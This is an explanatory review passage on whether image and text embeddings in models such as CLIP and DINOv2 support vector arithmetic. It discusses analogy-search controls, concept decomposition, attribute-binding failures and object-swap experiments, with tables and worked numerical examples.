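Searches for the answer to a word analogy usually exclude the input words, which can make the arithmetic look more successful than it is. Suppose "king" lies at (5, 1), "queen" at (5, −1), "man" at (1, 0.3) and "woman" at (1, −0.3). King minus man plus woman is (5, 0.4), which is 0.6 from "king" and 1.4 from "queen". The nearest word is "king", so the search returns "queen" only because "king" is excluded. If "queen" is already the closest other word to "king", searching near "king" would return it without any arithmetic. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) note in *Linear Spaces of Meanings* that other researchers have pointed out limitations of linear analogies.

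A study can guard against this by leaving the inputs among the candidates and by checking what the search returns before adding or subtracting any vector. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues do neither explicitly. A rickshaw looks much like a horse cart, so it may already have been a close neighbour before they subtracted the horse. The panda example is more convincing because the classes closest to panda minus brown bear included a soccer ball, which shares little with a panda except its black and white pattern.

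The generator example avoids the usual form of the problem because the generator produces an image instead of choosing an answer from a list. The woman's input vectors came from pictures without glasses, so leaving them unchanged would not have produced glasses.

### Editing pictures with words

CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and its training gives an image and its caption similar vectors, usually called embeddings. Because image and text embeddings share a space, one can try to edit a picture's embedding with words. *Joint Visual-Textual Embedding for Multimodal Style Search* (2019) describes this for an earlier model, where a shopper's query is the embedding of a product photograph plus the vectors of desired attributes minus those of undesired ones.

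The SIMAT test, which Couairon and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures how well the idea works. It computes

f(image) + λ(t(new caption) − t(old caption)),

where t is the text embedding and λ sets the strength of the edit, and retrieves the image with the closest embedding. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a score of 36.02 for a CLIP model fine-tuned with its ordinary loss, and a score 18% higher with extra loss terms that bring image and text embeddings closer together. *Geodesic Multi-Modal Mixup for Robust Fine-Tuning* (2022) uses the same test to compare ways of fine-tuning. The matching control here is λ = 0, which leaves the image's embedding unedited, so any success at that setting owes nothing to the arithmetic.

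This arithmetic combines image and text embeddings, so a low score could mean that the image embeddings don't change linearly, or that they change linearly but in a different direction from the text embeddings.

### Do embeddings split into concept vectors?

Trager and colleagues define a set of embeddings as decomposable if each one is a sum with one vector for each of its concepts, so that, for instance,

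u(blue bike) = u₀ + u(blue) + u(bike),

where u₀ is the average of all the embeddings. They call u(blue) an "ideal word". It isn't the embedding of the word "blue". One computes it by averaging the embeddings of "a blue bike", "a blue house" and so on, and subtracting u₀, much as Deep Feature Interpolation computes a moustache. They apply this to captions and find that the sums are often good approximations.

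CLIP's probability for a caption given an image is proportional to the exponential of the dot product of their embeddings. If each caption's embedding is the sum of a vector for its colour and a vector for its object, this exponential is the product of a colour factor and an object factor. Trager and colleagues prove that caption embeddings decompose into such sums exactly when colour and object are independent given any image, provided that the image embeddings span the whole space.

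CLIP usually rescales image embeddings to length 1, so they lie on a sphere, but the sum of two such embeddings generally does not. According to the review of earlier work in *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), CLIP's image embeddings are approximately linear after projection onto a flat space that touches the sphere. The paper itself looks for linear structure among neighbouring embeddings, which would support small edits but not necessarily large ones.

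*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) gives conditions under which embeddings must be additive. Suppose every concept has two values, and linear classifiers learn to read these values from the embeddings of only some combinations. If the classifiers must be right for every combination, and must give the same probabilities whichever permitted subset they were trained on, then the embeddings must be exact sums of concept vectors. The changes for different concepts, such as red to blue and cube to sphere, must also be perpendicular. Requiring identical probabilities is a strong condition, which the paper describes as an idealisation.

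They then measured how close real networks come, using pictures of single objects. Their score is R², the share of the embeddings' variance that the sums explain. Models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and an untrained network between 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the pictures. So the additive structure is partial, and some of it exists before training. These scores slightly overstate how well sums explain whole embeddings, because the researchers first discarded the parts of each embedding that their classifiers did not use.

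The directions were closer to the theory. Changes in different concepts had an average similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, where 0 means perpendicular, compared with 0.32 in the untrained network. Across networks, higher R² correlated with better recognition of unseen combinations, but better training in general could produce both.

One of the collections, dSprites, contains images of simple shapes and has six concepts, including horizontal and vertical position. In a recent DINO model, changing a shape's vertical position moved the embedding in a nearly constant direction. One can therefore add "higher up" as an attribute, like a smile, at least for a picture with one object.

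### Red cube, blue sphere

With two objects, a pure sum of concept vectors runs into trouble. A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere would have the embedding

u₀ + u(red) + u(cube) + u(blue) + u(sphere),

and so would a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere, because the order of the terms does not matter. The embedding would record four concepts but not which colour belongs to which shape. The same applies to position. If "left" and "right" are separate vectors, the sum for a strawberry on the left and a dog on the right equals the sum for the reverse arrangement.

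Trager and colleagues' theorem leads to the same difficulty from another side. If colour and shape are independent given the image, the probabilities of four captions must satisfy

p(red cube) × p(blue sphere) = p(blue cube) × p(red sphere).

A model that matched captions to the picture correctly might give the first two captions 0.45 each and the others 0.05 each. The left side would then be 0.2025 and the right side 0.0025, so the caption embeddings could not be pure sums. This follows from the theorem but is not a published result. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) gives a formal version of the argument for CLIP. It assumes, among other things, that changing an object's attribute moves its embedding only slightly, and derives identical embeddings for the two pictures.

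Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested whether CLIP makes this confusion. They first gave it a picture of two objects and two captions, one correct and one with the attributes swapped. They then trained linear classifiers to predict the colour or other attribute of a named object from the image embedding alone. The test combinations did not occur in the classifiers' training data.

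| Pictures | Correct caption chosen | Attribute read from image embedding |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (coloured geometric shapes) | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| PUG:SPAR (animals, attributes tied to sides) | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, attributes on either side) | 0.50 | 0.95 |

CLIP's accuracy on the captions was close to the chance level of 0.5, even though its image embeddings contained the information it needed. For the classifiers, 0.5 is a more appropriate baseline than the 0.12 chance level for eight attributes that Koishigarina and colleagues use, because a classifier can be right half the time by guessing between two colours if the embedding records only which two are present. As a control, the researchers trained a version of CLIP to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. Its image embeddings gave 0.66, which is also well below the result of 0.96.

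The confusion therefore arises mostly when CLIP compares images with text. Koishigarina and colleagues reduced it by applying a single matrix to the text embeddings, without changing either encoder. Arithmetic that uses only image embeddings may avoid the problem, but edits made with words are subject to it. The confusion could also affect methods that describe images by matching them to a list of words. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) starts with such matching, though it then learns how the concepts combine. FeatInv, by contrast, reduced a concept by modifying parts of the image's own features.

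### Vectors for combinations

An embedding can be a sum and still record which colour belongs to which shape if the vector for "red cube" differs from u(red) + u(cube). The embedding of a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere is then u(red cube) + u(blue sphere), and swapping the colours changes both terms. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* tests this idea by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain a given object. With separate averages for each of an object's two positions, sums of object vectors explained 84% of the variance in CLIP's embeddings of the PUG:SPARE pictures, and sums of concept vectors explained 71%. Without separate averages for each position, the object sums explained 75%, compared with 47% in an untrained network.

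The paper also subtracts each kind of vector and retrains linear classifiers on what remains. Subtracting the concept vectors lowers accuracy from 0.94 to 0.05 for single concepts, but only from 0.96 to 0.85 for whole objects. Subtracting the object vectors reduces object accuracy to 0.01. As a control, the paper subtracts the vectors of the wrong objects, and accuracy stays at 0.92.

This is weaker evidence for object vectors than it looks, because part of the result follows from how the paper computes them. Linear classifiers depend heavily on differences between class averages, and subtracting the averages removes those differences in any network. Object accuracy also fell to zero in the untrained network. The control is flawed too, because each object always received the same wrong vector, so the vector itself identifies the object. In the untrained network, this subtraction raised accuracy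 from 0.71 to 0.88. Koishigarina and colleagues' result for untouched embeddings is better evidence that embeddings distinguish combinations.

Giving each combination of concepts its own vector requires many more vectors. Eight colours and three shapes need 11 concept vectors but 24 object vectors, and the number of object vectors grows quickly with more concepts. A simple rule for making an object's vector from its concepts could reduce what a network has to learn, but CLIP seems to have no such rule. In the paper, small networks were trained to predict CLIP's image embeddings from lists of concepts. For objects left out of the training, the predictions contained the right concepts 97% of the time but the right objects at most 17% of the time.

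One suitable rule would be to multiply the colour and shape values within each object, then add the products. Let red be 3, blue 1, cube 2 and sphere 1. Adding all four numbers gives 7 for either pairing. Multiplying within each object first gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 for the red cube and blue sphere, but 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 for the blue cube and red sphere. Transformers trained from scratch on enough artificial scenes learned something close to this rule and could recognise objects they had never seen. A rule of this form did not fit CLIP or DINOv2.

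### Swapping one object for another

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* also contains the closest numerical counterpart to the strawberry experiment. It takes the embedding of a scene with two objects, subtracts the vector of one and adds the vector of a replacement that differs in one attribute:

f(scene) − u(red cube) + u(green cube).

Both object vectors contain the baseline, so it cancels. The test then looks for the closest real scene, with no stated exclusion of the original. The original is a strong competitor because it differs from the target in only one attribute of one object.

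The table gives the share of edits that produced the intended scene. "Shared" means the two objects in the original scene had an attribute in common, as with a red cube beside a red sphere. For the last two columns, the researchers took object vectors from pictures of a single object and applied them to scenes with two.

| Pictures and network | Averaged, none shared | Averaged, shared | Single-object, none shared | Single-object, shared |
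|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, CLIP | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| CLEVR, DINOv2 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Flat CLEVR shapes, CLIP | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Flat CLEVR shapes, DINOv2 | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.03 |

Editing works very well when the objects have nothing in common and mostly fails when they do. The paper suggests that the contributions of similar objects overlap, which makes it hard to remove one without disturbing the other. But if features added perfectly, subtracting one object's contribution would leave the other's intact even if they overlapped. A more specific explanation is that a second red object adds less to a feature for redness than the first. Suppose the feature is 0 with no red objects, 1 with one and 1.2 with two. Subtracting the full contribution of a single red object from 1.2 leaves 0.2, but the correct value is 1 because one red object remains.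 Subtracting only a fifth of that contribution would give the correct value. This fits the paper's finding that weaker edits often work better when the objects share an attribute.

The strawberry pictures are an extreme case of sharing, since all their objects are strawberries. CLIP and DINOv2 are very different from AlexNet, and their embeddings describe the whole image in one vector, so the results don't transfer directly. But the results suggest that adding strawberries to strawberries may be harder than adding a strawberry to a dog.

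The researchers repeated the test on their 625 generated product photographs. The edited embedding was closest to the intended scene in 68% of cases, compared with 0.16% expected by chance. It was closer to the intended scene than to the original in 95% of cases. This second comparison is the control needed to address the criticism of word analogies.

However, neither the swaps nor the high R² values show that the embedding of a pair equals f(A) + f(B) − f(blank), because the averaged object vectors come from scenes that already contain two objects. If a network averaged its objects, as the object-pair tests suggest some layers might, each object would contribute half its usual strength to every such scene. These contributions would still add up perfectly, and every swap would work. Vectors from single-object pictures would then be twice as strong as they should be, which may be one reason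 they worked less well, although an edit that goes too far in the right direction can still land nearest the right scene. Distinguishing averaging from addition would require the embedding of an empty CLEVR scene and the distance between f(A) + f(B) − f(blank) and the embedding of the real pair, measured before any rescaling to length 1.
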